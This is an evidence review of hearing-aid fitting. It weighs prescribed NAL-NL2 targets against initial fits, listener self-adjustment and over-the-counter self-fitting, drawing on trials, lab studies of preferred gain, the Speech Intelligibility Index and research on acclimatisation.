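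| Trial | Participants | Average hearing loss | Initial fit: distance from target | Real-ear fit: distance from target | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 45, all new users | 34 dB | 5.3 dB | 3.2 dB | 60% initial, 22% real-ear |
| St. Louis | 24, all new users | 38 dB | 4.0 dB | 0.0 dB | 13% initial, 79% real-ear |
| American veterans | 22, all experienced | 51 dB | 11.0 dB | 6.5 dB | 32% initial, 68% real-ear |
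| Netherlands | 73, two-thirds new users | 44 dB | 6.9 dB, after wearers' comments | 3.8 dB | 67% real-ear |

The distances from target are only roughly comparable. The Manchester figures are root-mean-square errors, which count excess gain as well as shortfalls and give extra weight to large errors, while the others are average shortfalls. The veterans' and Dutch trials also used NAL-NL1, which prescribes about 3 dB more gain than its successor, NAL-NL2, so all four of their fits would be about 3 dB closer to an NAL-NL2 target.

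### Why the wearers disagreed

The size of the mismatch is probably the main reason. In Manchester the two programmes differed by only about 3 dB at high pitches, close to the smallest difference a wearer can perceive. In St. Louis the gap averaged 4 dB but was much larger in the treble. At 4,000 Hz, the default fit fell 4 to 24 dB short of the target for speech at 65 dB, and 11 to 30 dB short for soft speech. Someone whose aid is 20 dB short at that pitch misses many consonants and can easily hear the improvement when the missing sound is restored.

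On this reading, people prefer the target to an alternative that leaves out a lot of speech, but want slightly less than the target when the alternative is already close to it. That would fit the developers' reason for lowering the formula, but four trials are too few to establish the pattern.

The devices differed as well. The default in St. Louis gave soft and loud sounds nearly the same gain, so it did little to help with quiet voices. The Manchester team argue that manufacturers' software has become more accurate, which would make the older trials a poor guide to some current aids. But the St. Louis software also fell short of the real NAL-NL2 target when it used its own version of NAL-NL2 instead of the manufacturer's formula, though perhaps by less.

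Differences in hearing loss explain less than they appear to in the table. The veterans had clearly worse hearing than the people in Manchester and more to gain from extra amplification. But the gap between Manchester and St. Louis is only 4 dB, and some of it exists only because the Manchester average includes thresholds at 250 Hz, where people with age-related loss usually hear well.

The instructions may have mattered more. In Manchester, a person who disliked one programme could leave it by pressing a button. Almufarrij and colleagues acknowledge that an early dislike may have kept some participants from giving both programmes a proper chance, or from getting used to the brighter one. People in the other three trials had to use each setting for weeks. They then compared the current setting with their memory of the previous one, a harder but better informed judgement.

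The Manchester team also suggest that people's preferences might have changed if they had been shown that persevering with a programme would improve their performance. If so, the 60 per cent is the share who prefer the gentler sound when nobody has told them what they might lose by choosing it. A wearer who knew about the St. Louis word scores might still choose the gentler sound, and that choice would deserve more weight.

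### Comfort against clarity

The disagreement between these trials reflects an old division in how clinicians fit hearing aids. In *Audiologist- Versus Patient-Driven Hearing Aid Fitting Protocols*, Lindley, Palmer and colleagues (2001) noted that audiologist-driven fitting provides more gain at high pitches and so is predicted to improve understanding of speech. They also noted that its central assumption is that the wearer will eventually adapt to the prescribed sound. Patient-driven fitting gives more weight to how the aid sounds to the wearer now.

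The Dutch trial compared the audiologists' fit with one based on the wearers' comments. The fit based on comments gave gain well below the target at almost every pitch. The audiologists' fit came closer but was still about 9 dB short at 4,000 Hz. People recognised words in quiet better with the audiologists' fit, but found loud sounds more pleasant with the one based on their comments.

This trial is unusual because about two-thirds of the participants ended up rejecting a setting that their own comments had shaped. Those comments expressed momentary preferences, while participants' preferences after six weeks with each setting were closer to considered ones. For the remaining participants, the two may well have agreed, and a rule that always overrode the wearer's comments would have served them badly.

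In the 2021 review, Almufarrij and colleagues estimated that a real-ear fit lets people in quiet follow speech that is about 2.5 dB softer, a difference that may be just noticeable. In noise the advantage was about half a decibel, probably too little to notice. Together with the St. Louis word scores, this suggests that a person who chooses a moderately gentler setting for comfort loses mainly soft speech in quiet rooms, such as a murmured remark from across the table, and loses little in a restaurant.

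The estimate for noise may understate how well the matched fit works in a very loud restaurant. The noise in St. Louis was at 65 dB, and the investigators later found that the aid's directional microphones did not favour sound from the front until the noise reached 70 dB. At 75 dB and above, only the matched fit kept that advantage.

Choosing between two expert targets involves similar trade-offs. *Consensus on Hearing Aid Candidature and Fitting for Mild Hearing Loss*, a survey of British specialists' views, reports a study in which people with tinnitus, a ringing or buzzing that has no outside source, preferred the NAL-NL1 formula for speech, while the DSL formula made their tinnitus less audible. One likely reason is that DSL amplifies soft and low-pitched sounds more, which can mask the ringing. The researchers recommended storing both as separate programmes and letting the wearer switch.

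The ranking changes again for other purposes. According to the review *Factors in the Effective Use of Hearing Aids*, wearers often find the NAL formulas more comfortable than manufacturers' own methods, but a newer version of DSL is better for understanding speech in quiet. Even with correct measurements, an audiologist has to know what the person wants to hear, or stop hearing, before choosing a formula.

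### Giving the wearer the controls

In these comparisons, someone other than the wearer worked out both settings, even where the wearer's comments influenced one of them. Sabin, Van Tasell and colleagues instead let some participants set the gain themselves in *Validation of a Self-Fitting Method for Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, using a Bose prototype with the two Ear Machine wheels. An audiologist first fitted all 75 participants using real-ear measurement, then fine-tuned the fitting about five days later. The researchers then assigned participants alternately to two groups. Thirty-seven kept the audiologist's setting, with a volume control that could raise or lower it by 8 dB. The other 38 started from no gain and found their own setting with the wheels.

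Over the following month, the self-choosers settled on overall gain 1.8 dB lower than the audiologist had given them, just above the 1.5 dB change in overall level that people with hearing loss can detect. Within single frequency bands, their settings typically differed from the audiologist's by 5.6 dB, so they agreed with the audiologist more closely about loudness than about tone. Self-choosers with worse hearing chose more gain, as a formula would prescribe, but the increase was smaller than in the other group. Each extra 10 dB of hearing loss went with about 2.9 dB more gain among self-choosers and 4.2 dB more in the other group. If that trend continued, people with severe loss would choose much less gain than a professional would give them, but the trial included hardly anyone whose thresholds exceeded 60 dB.

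By this stage, the audiologist had already departed from the prescription because many wearers had complained of feedback, the whistling that occurs when an aid picks up its own output. Reducing the gain was almost the only remedy this prototype allowed, and in 12 per cent of ears the audiologist had cut it by more than 10 dB at one or more of the main speech frequencies. The 1.8 dB is therefore the difference from a reduced prescription, and the difference from NAL-NL2 was probably greater.

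The instructions people received may also have brought their choices closer to the formula. The audiologists told them to go back and forth between the wheels until they could understand the talker as clearly as possible, and to aim for pleasant sound only with music. NAL-NL2 is also designed to prioritize speech. People told only to make themselves comfortable might have chosen different settings.

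Participants rated the sound in daily life by pressing a star on the app whenever they could not improve it further. The self-choosers' ratings averaged 4.0 stars out of five, and the other group's averaged 3.6. After a rating, the aid went silent for about ten seconds, and the app offered a blind comparison between the person's current setting and the audiologist's. On a scale from -2 (strong preference for the audiologist's) to +2 (strong preference for their own), the self-choosers averaged 0.59. The other group, who compared the audiologist's setting with their own adjustments to it, averaged 0.19.

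Sabin and colleagues concede that people may have learned to recognise their own settings and favoured them because they felt ownership of them. They doubt that this explains the difference between the groups, since both groups had made adjustments. But someone who had only changed the volume slightly had a setting close to the audiologist's, so there was less difference to recognise or prefer. The difference in star ratings avoids this particular problem and is the better evidence that freedom to adjust improved the sound.

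The groups did not differ on the QuickSIN speech-in-noise test, but this is weak evidence about whether the lower gain did harm, because the test speech was loud enough that amplification hardly helped anyone. The average benefit was 0.4 dB for the self-choosers and zero for the others. A test with soft speech, where the St. Louis fits differed most, would have been more informative. Self-reported benefit on the APHAB was 14.6 points for the self-choosers and 11.9 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

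The US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders funded the research through a grant that went first to the company behind Ear Machine and then to Bose, which employed three of the four authors. Northwestern University ran the trial under a subcontract.

Presets give users much less freedom than two wheels, but they can also perform about as well as an audiologist's fitting. Venkitakrishnan, Urbanski and Wu (2022), in *Validation of a Fitting Method for Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids*, compared an audiologist's fitting with a set of four presets. Laboratory tests and a questionnaire about daily life showed no significant difference, but 54 per cent of participants preferred the presets and 32 per cent preferred the audiologist's fitting. This makes it a little more likely that people in the later trial by Wu and colleagues were happier with the full service because of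 counselling and follow-up, more than because of finer control of the gain.

Yellamsetty and Lewis (2024), in *Evaluation of outcomes in a clinical trial*, compared self-fitting with best-practice fitting by an audiologist. The 40 participants were in California, and most had worn hearing aids before. Each person wore the same device for two weeks with a self-fitted setting and two weeks with an audiologist's, without knowing which was which. Self-fitting scored better on the APHAB questionnaire by an average of half a point, with a confidence interval that extended to about 3 points in the audiologist's favour. On the QuickSIN, a test of understanding speech in noise, the two settings were within 0.2 dB of each other.

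The two settings also produced very similar output in the ear, differing by an average of 2.9 dB, so a large difference in benefit would have been surprising. The article calls the self-fitting procedure user-directed but does not explain whether people judged by ear or took a hearing test. The result is therefore better evidence for this product than for users' judgement. An anonymous hearing-aid manufacturer funded the trial and supplied equipment and participants.

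Individual results varied a good deal around the averages. Judging by the spread of the scores, about a third of participants had scores that differed between the two settings, in either direction, by more than 10 points, the usual threshold for a meaningful difference in one person. Some of this variation must be noise, since people filled in the questionnaire only once per setting. But some people may really have done better with one setting, and a trial that tested each setting only once cannot identify them.

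In a 2023 crossover trial, 28 adults used hearing aids without a professional setting them. For four weeks they wore Lexie B2 aids and adjusted the loudness and the balance of bass and treble themselves. For another four they wore the B2 Plus, whose app tested their hearing and calculated the gain. This is close to a direct comparison between settings chosen by the listener and settings calculated by a formula.

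The two methods showed no meaningful difference in overall benefit on the APHAB, speech in noise or gain measured in the ear. On two IOI-HA questions, people reported higher satisfaction and longer daily use when they had made the adjustments themselves. But the total IOI-HA score was the same for both methods, and one or two differences among seven questions can easily arise by chance. The hours of use were also the wearers' own estimates.

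If the differences are real, better sound probably doesn't explain them, because the gain was so similar. Taking part in the fitting, or knowing that they can change the result, may make people more willing to wear a hearing aid. A clinic could offer that too, by starting from the prescribed target and letting the wearer adjust it within limits.

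## Laboratory studies of what listeners choose for themselves

In a laboratory, researchers can play the same speech at the same level to everyone, ask each person to set the gain several times, and then count the words they understand at the gain they chose. They can then measure how far people move from the prescribed target, whether they choose the same setting again, and how much speech understanding they lose with their chosen setting. The settings are momentary preferences, since people listen for minutes rather than weeks.

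### How far people move from the target

Nelson, Perry and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility*, tested thirty people aged 59 to 78 with mild to moderate hearing loss. Each person sat in a soundproof booth and heard a woman reading aloud at 65 dB, sometimes in quiet and sometimes against noise that the researchers had recorded in three local restaurants at lunchtime and played through 48 loudspeakers around the listener. Participants listened through an iPod running the Ear Machine app, which amplified sound much as a hearing aid would and had two wheels for adjusting it. Each trial began at the person's own prescribed NAL-NL2 target, and the researchers asked them to turn the wheels until the voice was as clear as possible. Bose, which employed one of the researchers, supplied the devices.

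In quiet, people chose an average of 6.8 dB of gain at low pitches, where the formula prescribed 2.4 dB. At high pitches they went below the target in 41 of 60 trials and above it in the other 19. Individuals differed widely. Across all conditions, high-pitch settings ranged from 38 dB below the target to 16 dB above it, and low-pitch settings from 23 dB below to 24 dB above. A few people account for the extremes, but low-pitch settings still covered about 20 dB without the two most unusual listeners. Listeners started at the target, and anyone who didn't bother to adjust the wheels would have stayed there, so the starting point probably reduced the spread, if anything.

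People also turned the gain down more than the formula's compression did as the noise grew louder. They made nearly the same adjustments in real restaurant noise as in steady noise with the same balance of pitches, so they were apparently responding to that balance much more than to the clatter and chatter.

If a person's age or hearing history predicted these choices, a better formula could make the choices for them. Perry, Nelson and Van Tasell (2019), in *Listener Factors Explain Little Variability in Self-Adjusted Hearing Aid Gain*, looked for such predictors in the same experiment. They tested age, gender, hearing thresholds, experience with hearing aids, tolerance of noise and the acoustics of the outer ear. People with better hearing and less than two years' experience tended to choose less gain, relative to the target, than experienced users with worse hearing. But these factors explained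 no more than 10 per cent of the differences between people, so an audiologist who knew all of them would still have had little idea how a given client would adjust the gain.

*Hearing Aid Self-Adjustment* (Mackersie, Boothroyd and Garudadri, 2020) reports a San Diego study in which 24 experienced hearing-aid users adjusted their sound with the three-control Goldilocks system. All began from one generic setting, which suited a typical mild to moderate loss and was weaker than most of them needed. The researchers told them to turn each control up until it was too much, down until it was too little, and then to find the point that was just right. On average, people finished close to their NAL-NL2 targets, and at some high pitches up to 5 dB above them. Individuals again varied, ranging on their second attempt in quiet from 7 dB below the target to 17 dB above it at high pitches, and from 14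 dB below to 5 dB above at low ones.

Most of Nelson's listeners wanted less treble than the formula prescribed, while the San Diego group wanted slightly more. The equipment and instructions differed, and 12 of Nelson's 30 listeners were new to hearing aids, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. It isn't safe to assume that people generally prefer less treble than the target. Preferences varied widely among listeners in both laboratories, as expected when the target is designed for the average listener.

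### Whether people choose the same setting again

Nelson's listeners set the gain twice in every condition. The second setting was within 5 dB of the first in 55 per cent of cases and within 10 dB in 81 per cent. The repeated settings were therefore imprecise, though they were consistent compared with the differences between people.

People's ranking relative to one another was more stable. Those who chose more gain than others in light noise also did so in heavier noise, with correlations of about 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). For high pitches, the correlation between the gain people chose in quiet and in the loudest noise fell to 0.44. Nelson and colleagues suggest that people may weigh comfort and sound quality differently when speech is very easy or extremely hard to follow.

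The San Diego listeners were somewhat more consistent, at least in the overall level they chose. On their second attempt, 21 of the 24 came within 5 dB of their first setting in quiet, and 16 did with other voices in the background. The second attempt took about two and a quarter minutes on average, half as long as the first.

Listeners whose first setting was furthest from the target tended to move back towards it on the second attempt, by up to 5 dB. Mackersie and colleagues see this as a reason to have people adjust their hearing aids at least twice. Chance alone would produce some of the movement, because an unusually high first attempt tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if the listener has learned nothing. The advice is still good, since two attempts give a better idea of what someone likes than one.

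In a later Goldilocks experiment, reported in *Amplification Self-Adjustment*, Boothroyd, Retana and Mackersie (2022) had 22 adults set the gain six times each. On average, people came within 4 dB of their own mean at both high and low pitches. Two-thirds were within 5 dB of the NAL-NL2 target at high pitches, and just over half were at low pitches. The researchers found no sign that hearing-aid users were more consistent than people who had never worn aids.

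People may be less consistent when they have more to adjust. Yun, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition*, gave listeners a single knob that changed the gain in six frequency bands over a series of 50 trials. Each series began from random gains between -30 and +30 dB. Two results from the same person, at least a week apart, differed by roughly 10 to 15 dB. The listeners were 20 young people with normal hearing, who did not need amplification and perhaps had no firm opinion about it, so people with hearing loss might be more consistent.

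Kursun, Shola and colleagues (2025), in *Variability of self-adjusted gain characteristics*, tested 20 older adults with hearing loss. In one procedure, each made 30 adjustments on a touchscreen. The gain they chose varied most at 4,000 and 8,000 Hz and least at 1,000 and 2,000 Hz. For most people, the average became steadily more precise with more adjustments, as would be expected if their choices varied around a fairly stable preference. If so, a single adjustment is a rough estimate of that preference, especially in the treble, which matters for algorithms that learn from such choices.

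### Why the cost in speech understanding can be small

Seventeen of Nelson's listeners returned for a speech test, in which they repeated sentences with the NAL-NL2 setting and with their own. Average scores for the two settings were similar in quiet and at every noise level. In more than 80 per cent of cases, a person's two scores were within 10 percentage points of each other. At two of the noise levels, people who had cut the gain more tended to lose more words, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only 17 people, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

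One listener did very badly in heavy noise with a setting that had less treble than any other in the study. On the other attempt in that noise, the same person chose a setting with 16.6 dB more treble. A hearing aid that saved the first setting would have served this person poorly, but a second attempt would have been enough to raise doubts about that setting.

The Speech Intelligibility Index, an American standard, helps to explain why most people lost so little. It expresses how much of the useful information in speech a listener can hear, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate it, one divides speech into frequency bands, multiplies the importance of each band by the share of speech that is audible there, and adds up the results:

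SII = I₁A₁ + I₂A₂ + … + IₙAₙ

The importance values, I, add up to 1. The level of speech in any band varies over a range of about 30 dB, from 15 dB above its average to 15 dB below. The audible share, A, is the fraction of that range above both the listener's hearing threshold and any background noise.

Suppose that amplified speech in one band runs from 35 to 65 dB, and the listener hears only what is above 47 dB. Then 18 of the 30 dB are audible, a share of 0.6. If the listener turns the gain down by 6 dB, the speech runs from 29 to 59 dB, 12 dB are audible, and the share falls to 0.4. If the band has an importance of 0.2, this 0.2 drop in the share lowers the index by 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

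In the first Goldilocks study, listeners got about 95 per cent of words right in short sentences at an index of 0.6, because they could guess a good deal from context. At their NAL-NL2 targets, the San Diego listeners would have had an average index of 0.78. A listener who gives up 0.04 from that level should hardly notice the loss in ordinary conversation.

The same 6 dB can cost nothing, or much more, depending on the situation:

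| Situation | Effect of 6 dB less gain | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| One band of importance 0.2, speech partly audible | Audible share falls by 0.2 | -0.04 |
| Same band, even the softest speech more than 6 dB above threshold | All of the speech remains audible | 0 |
| Same band, noise still well above threshold after the cut | Speech and noise fall together, so the share stays the same | 0 |
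| Every band, speech partly audible in all of them | Every audible share falls by 0.2 | -0.20 |

Gain mattered so little in the restaurant conditions mainly because of the noise. Turning a hearing aid up cannot make speech audible when noise masks it, and turning it down does little harm. In quiet, gain mattered little because the hearing losses were mild to moderate and the voice was at 65 dB. People could hear more than half of the useful information with either setting, which was enough to understand nearly every sentence.

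The San Diego listeners' own settings gave an average index of 0.76, only 0.02 lower than the prescribed targets would have given. But a small average loss can include much larger losses for a few people. After the second adjustment, three of the 24 listeners had an index below 0.6, whereas none would have with the prescribed targets.

Boothroyd and colleagues raised and lowered the overall output by 7 dB from the level each person had chosen, to see how much room for error that choice left. They tested how well listeners recognised speech sounds in single words, which provide less context than sentences. Neither change significantly affected the average score, so a few decibels either way evidently made little difference to the typical listener.

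### When the cost is larger

Cutting gain in every band at once is more serious, particularly when much of the speech is already inaudible. If the audible share is 0.6 in every band, the index is 0.6, and reducing gain by 6 dB in every band lowers it to 0.4. Sentence scores level off towards the top of the index, so listeners lose many more words when it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 than when it falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

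Lower gain is most likely to do harm when speech is soft. *On the Use of Hearing Aid Algorithms in Industrial Noise* cites an earlier comparison in which hearing aids improved understanding of speech at 53 and 63 dB but gave no benefit at 83 and 93 dB. Most studies of self-adjustment use speech at about 65 dB, so they provide little evidence on whether lower gain does harm. The same is true of the speech test in the trial by Sabin and colleagues.

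Perry's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Self-adjustment of Hearing Aid Amplification*, tested softer speech. Fifteen people set the gain while listening to a voice at 55 dB, a normal level for conversation in a quiet room. With those settings, everyone recognised at least 90 per cent of the key words in sentences at the same level, as they did with NAL-NL2. When the sentences dropped to 45 dB, they averaged 79.8 per cent with their own settings and 91.7 per cent with NAL-NL2. That 12-point gap is large enough to matter in conversation, although three of the 15 never received a correct NAL-NL2 fitting, so the two averages may not cover exactly the same people.

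When these people set the gain with the voice at 45 dB, they chose more on average than NAL-NL2 prescribed, so it would be wrong to conclude that they had sacrificed soft speech for comfort. Perry thought these stronger settings would probably have matched the formula's scores but did not test them. The experiment also left out everyday sounds that extra gain would amplify, such as a humming refrigerator, so people might choose less gain at home.

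Participants also compared pairs of settings without knowing which was which. At 45 dB, they tended to prefer the setting that let them understand more. At 55 dB, where nearly all the settings gave high scores, there was no clear link between preference and understanding. People seem to care about clarity when the settings affect it, but when they choose a setting while listening to an ordinary voice, they cannot take into account a soft one they have not yet heard.

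A formula uses compression to give soft voices extra gain, but many self-adjustment systems give the user no direct control over compression. The San Diego device compressed sound less than NAL-NL2 would have, so it gave soft voices too little extra gain, and users could not correct this with the three controls. Recognition of speech sounds fell rapidly once the voice dropped below 60 dB, even though people's settings for ordinary conversation were close to the target. The formula could reasonably set the compression while the wearer adjusts loudness and tone, trying the settings on a soft voice as well as other sounds.

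The index also does not measure how tiring it is to listen, or whether cutlery sounds harsh. Unlike the method behind NAL-NL2, its basic form does not account for how little a badly damaged ear gets from audible sound. Two settings with the same index can therefore be quite different in daily use.

### How much a single choice can tell

When an audiologist turns up the treble by 3 dB and asks whether that is better, the client may be unable to judge. Hearing-aid users comparing two versions of a short sentence typically need a difference of 4 to 12 dB in one broad range of pitches before they call one better than the other, and they need the largest difference in the treble. *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech* notes that a change probably has to be larger to alter someone's opinion of a sound than to be noticed.

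Longer samples make listeners' answers slightly more reliable. With two seconds of continuous speech, the typical listener gave reliable answers for 67 per cent of the adjustments, and with four seconds for 75 per cent. Six seconds brought no further improvement.

People who can hear a difference between settings may not have a settled preference. Keidser, Dillon and Convery found in 2008 that 83 per cent of their participants heard the settings they compared as different, but only 25 per cent chose between them reliably. Mackersie and colleagues suggest that one person may find a whole range of settings acceptable and stop at a different point in it each time. A switch within that range is not a change in preference, so an audiologist has little reason to resist it or to treat it as important.

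A range of acceptable settings would also explain why the starting point affects the setting people choose. Someone might be content with anything from 15 to 23 dB of gain at high pitches. They would turn the aid down to 23 dB if it started at 30, and up to 15 dB if it started at 5. The two results would differ by 8 dB, although the person's taste had not changed.

Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008) gave people adjustable hearing aids that started above the prescribed target in one condition and below it in the other. The starting level partly determined the level people chose. But according to Perry and colleagues, the controls covered a range of only 16 dB around each starting level, and many people reached the end of it. Some may have wanted to go further, in which case the experiment overstates the effect of the starting level.

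The San Diego results suggest that exploration can weaken that pull. People there started from a weak setting and were told to go too far in both directions before settling. On average, they finished close to the target or above it. The order of the controls still had a small effect. When Boothroyd and colleagues had people adjust the treble first, rather than the overall loudness, the chosen settings had 2 to 3 dB less output below 1,000 Hz. Whoever designs the controls and chooses the starting point therefore has some influence over what the user "prefers". This is a good reason to start at the prescribed target, which at least has a known purpose.

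### Different settings for speech and music

Listeners' preferences also depend on what they are hearing. In *Perceived Sound Quality Dimensions Influencing Frequency-Gain Shaping Preferences for Hearing Aid-Amplified Speech*, Vaisberg, Beaulac and colleagues (2021) asked 22 people with hearing loss to choose between versions of male speech, female speech, pop and classical music. On average, they wanted more bass than their prescriptions gave for all four, and by far the most for music. They also wanted less treble for pop and the male voice. Preferences for speech were related to how intelligible and loud it seemed, and those for music to how full and sharp it sounded.

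Vaisberg and colleagues conclude that most listeners should keep the prescribed gain for speech and have a different setting for music. A person who turns up the bass for a concert and returns to the prescribed gain for the conversation afterwards is not being inconsistent. If the hearing aid averaged the two settings, it would have too much bass for the conversation and too little for the concert.

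## Whether preferences and outcomes change over months of use

A setting that someone chooses in a laboratory after two minutes may only reflect a first impression. Clinicians often tell new users who find their hearing aids loud or tinny that they will get used to the sound, and the case for holding people to a prescribed target depends partly on whether they do. As people acclimatise, they might come to prefer more gain, understand more speech with the gain they already have, or both.

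### Whether new users come to want more gain

Early evidence suggested that preferences hardly changed. In *A review and analysis* (2005), Convery and colleagues concluded that new and experienced hearing aid users preferred similar gain, and that new users' preferences did not change over their first 12 months. Keidser, O'Brien and colleagues (2006) reported the figures behind that conclusion in *Do new hearing aid users prefer less low-frequency, high-frequency, or overall gain*. Across three studies with 98 new and 77 experienced users, the two groups' preferred gain differed by no more than 2 dB. Manufacturers had nonetheless built reduced gain settings for new users into their software. Keidser's team added that nobody had yet tested the question with proper controls.

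Keidser, O'Brien and colleagues (2008) then ran a longer study of their own, *Variation in preferred gain with experience for hearing-aid users*, which followed 50 new users for 13 months and compared them with 26 experienced ones. Everyone's aids had three programmes: the NAL-NL1 prescription, a version with less bass, and a version with less treble. The researchers measured the gain new users preferred in daily life after one, four and 13 months.

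New hearing-aid users preferred less gain than experienced users, and the difference grew with the severity of the hearing loss. New users with greater loss came to prefer more gain over the year, but the change was incomplete at 13 months. Changes in how loud things seemed to them did not explain this change in preference. The researchers recommended helping new users adapt only if their hearing loss was more than mild.

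This dependence on severity may explain why the earlier studies found so little, since people with mild losses would have lowered any average. Over-the-counter aids are meant for mild to moderate loss, so many of their buyers belong to the group whose preferences seem least likely to rise with time.

Half of all participants, new and experienced together, preferred the programme with less treble, and their hearing tests did not predict who would. This preference is therefore probably not just a beginner's reaction. However, some of these people were rejecting a prescription that its developers later lowered by about 3 dB. According to Hearing Review's *What's New About NAL-NL2* (2012), several other studies conflicted with the finding behind NAL-NL2's allowance for new users, so that allowance remains open to dispute.

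### Whether understanding improves with practice

The idea that people learn to use amplified sound goes back to a 1992 experiment by Gatehouse, who gave four people a hearing aid in one ear. Over 12 weeks, they became better at recognising speech with the aid and worse at recognising it with the same ear unaided. Many researchers have since looked for the effect in larger groups.

In *Auditory acclimatization in new adult hearing aid users*, Wentzel, Swanepoel and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared new users with some kind of control. Of the 18 that tested speech recognition, ten found acclimatisation, seven did not, and one had mixed results. Of the eight that used questionnaires, three found acclimatisation, two did not, and three had mixed results. The reviewers rated only four of the 25 studies as good quality.

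Where people did improve, the gain was usually modest. *Auditory Acclimatization in New Hearing Aid Users*, a guide for clinicians by Wentzel, Swanepoel and colleagues, puts it at 2 to 3 dB in noise or a few percentage points in word recognition, mostly between the third and twelfth weeks. One study found a larger improvement, 4.1 dB in 30 days, among new users with more severe loss who wore their aids consistently. Those with milder loss or irregular use did not improve.

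People get better at a speech test by taking it again, so these studies need controls. In one of the more careful studies, new and experienced hearing aid users improved by similar amounts over 12 weeks, which suggests the gains came from practice with the test. *Hearing aid fitting*, a study of 24 people over their first year, had no control group, so it cannot separate practice with the test from adjustment to the hearing aids. *Changes in Hearing-Aid Benefit Following 1 or 2 Years of Hearing-Aid Use* reports only slight average changes in benefit after the first month, including among 49 people tested again after two years.

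This evidence gives limited support to the promise that people will get used to the prescribed sound. Someone with mild hearing loss who dislikes it may not understand much more speech after three months of use, though someone with severe loss has a better reason to wait.

### Self-fitted aids over a year

A low first setting would matter little if self-fitters began cautiously and then moved towards the target. Knoetze and colleagues measured this directly. In the first of their two experiments, 43 people in South Africa each fitted two of six over-the-counter products. For ordinary speech, the products averaged 7 to 10 dB below the NAL-NL2 target. Only 17.1 per cent of measurements at 4,000 Hz came within 5 dB of the target, compared with 75.9 per cent at 250 Hz.

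The second experiment followed 15 new users in Colorado, who fitted their own hearing aids and could adjust them through an app whenever they liked. The researchers measured the gain in the users' ears within five days and on four later visits, the last after about a year. For ordinary speech, the average shortfall was 5.7 dB at the start and 5.3 dB at the end. For soft speech, it was 7.7 dB at the start and 7.6 dB at the end. None of the changes was statistically significant.

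The sample was very small for this question. Three people withdrew early because they noticed too little benefit, and others missed visits. Only eight seem to have attended all five visits, and the published statistics imply that the main tests used just their 16 ears. Given the spread of the measurements, the tests could easily have missed an average drift of 2 dB towards the target, which is about as much as one would expect from the earlier research. The average could also hide one person turning the treble up while another turned it down. The three who withdrew may have been the people low gain suited least.

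The study did not record what people did with the controls, so stable gain does not show that they considered and rejected the alternatives. Not everyone had chosen the low gain initially, because four of the 15 wore the Lexie Lumen, whose app calculates the initial gain from a hearing test.

### Three explanations for stable low gain

The target may be too high for these users. Knoetze and colleagues point out that self-fitters do well in trials despite their lower gain, and in the South African trial their outcomes were still non-inferior after eight months. A formula based on averages will also be far off for some individuals. *Prevalence of excess binaural broadband loudness summation in the hearing-impaired population* compares NAL-NL2 with a loudness-based prescription. The two differed by more than 10 dB for about 30 per cent of new users. The comparison ignored which was higher, so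 it does not show that NAL-NL2 gives these users too much gain.

Another possibility is that people never explored other settings. Knoetze and colleagues cite studies in which only 15 to 20 per cent of participants who could ask for a change in gain did so. But in South Africa, two-thirds of the people whom audiologists had fitted to target asked for adjustments. Perhaps people readily complain about too much sound, such as the harsh clatter of cutlery, but rarely about too little, because they do not notice the remarks they miss.

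The remaining explanation is that people adapted to the lower setting. After a year, soft treble may sound normal, and the prescribed amount would then seem shrill to someone who might have accepted it at the start.

A trial could separate these explanations by having people who had settled on low gain wear the target setting for two months, with regular blind comparisons between the two:

| Explanation | What the wearer would prefer during two months at the target |
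|---|---|
| The target is too high for this person | The lower setting, from beginning to end |
| The person never explored | The target, within the first few days |
| The person adapted to the lower setting | The lower setting at first, then increasingly the target |

The trial would also need a test with soft speech, because a change in preference does not show that the new setting is better. A second group that started at the prescribed target would show how much the starting point affects the settings people end up with. Researchers would have to log every adjustment.

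Existing trials partly answer this question. Most of the St. Louis participants chose the target after wearing it for four weeks, so people whose settings fall far short of the target may not have tried other settings. In Manchester, where the two fits were similar, the preference for comfort did not change over six weeks, which looks more like a lasting preference.

### Raising the gain gradually

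Hayes, Pumford and Cornelisse (2012), in *Evaluation of an Automatic Adaptation Manager*, list four things that can happen when a clinician sets the full target at once and tells a new client to get used to it: the client may adapt, put up with the sound, become a half-hearted part-time wearer, or give up. A client who starts with a gentler setting may like it, but will then get used to that setting instead of the target.

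Many aids start low and raise the gain automatically to avoid both outcomes. Hayes and colleagues tested a version made by their employer, Unitron. It begins at a percentage of the target that depends on the wearer's age, hearing loss and experience, then adds 5 per cent a week, assuming ten hours of wear a day. With a target of 20 dB, each weekly step would be about 1 dB, too small for most people to notice.

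First-time hearing aid users often start with less gain than prescribed. In *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time*, Wong, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the manufacturer Oticon's records of 82,834 first-time users in mainland China. The initial gain was below the prescribed target for 87.2 per cent, although most of these people had at least moderately severe hearing loss. The records cover only the first session, so they do not show how many ever reached the target.

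There is little evidence that a gradual schedule works. In the Unitron study, 16 new and 20 experienced users wore the aids for five weeks. New users did not find a recorded voice in the sound booth any louder as the gain rose, and they tended to rate it as clearer. Few people turned the volume down to compensate. But no comparison group started at full target or stayed at the lower setting, so the study shows that people tolerated the increase but not whether it helped them. *Achieved Gain and Subjective Outcomes for a Wide-Bandwidth Contact Hearing Aid* (Arbogast, Moore and colleagues, 2019) reports that in trials of another device, the Earlens, a third of one group had automatic increases over one to six weeks, but it does not compare these people with the rest.

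In *Transitioning Hearing Aid Users with Severe and Profound Loss*, Convery and Keidser (2011) ran a randomised, double-blind trial with 23 experienced users whose old aids balanced pitches differently from what an earlier NAL formula prescribed. Everyone received new aids that matched their old sound. One group's gain then moved to the prescribed target in small steps over 15 weeks, while the other group's stayed the same.

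People in the first group accepted the change, and their ratings of loudness, sound quality and intelligibility stayed much the same, but their scores on speech tests got worse as the trial went on. When participants compared the two settings directly, they still preferred the old sound overall, though those who had made the transition had come to like the new one somewhat more.

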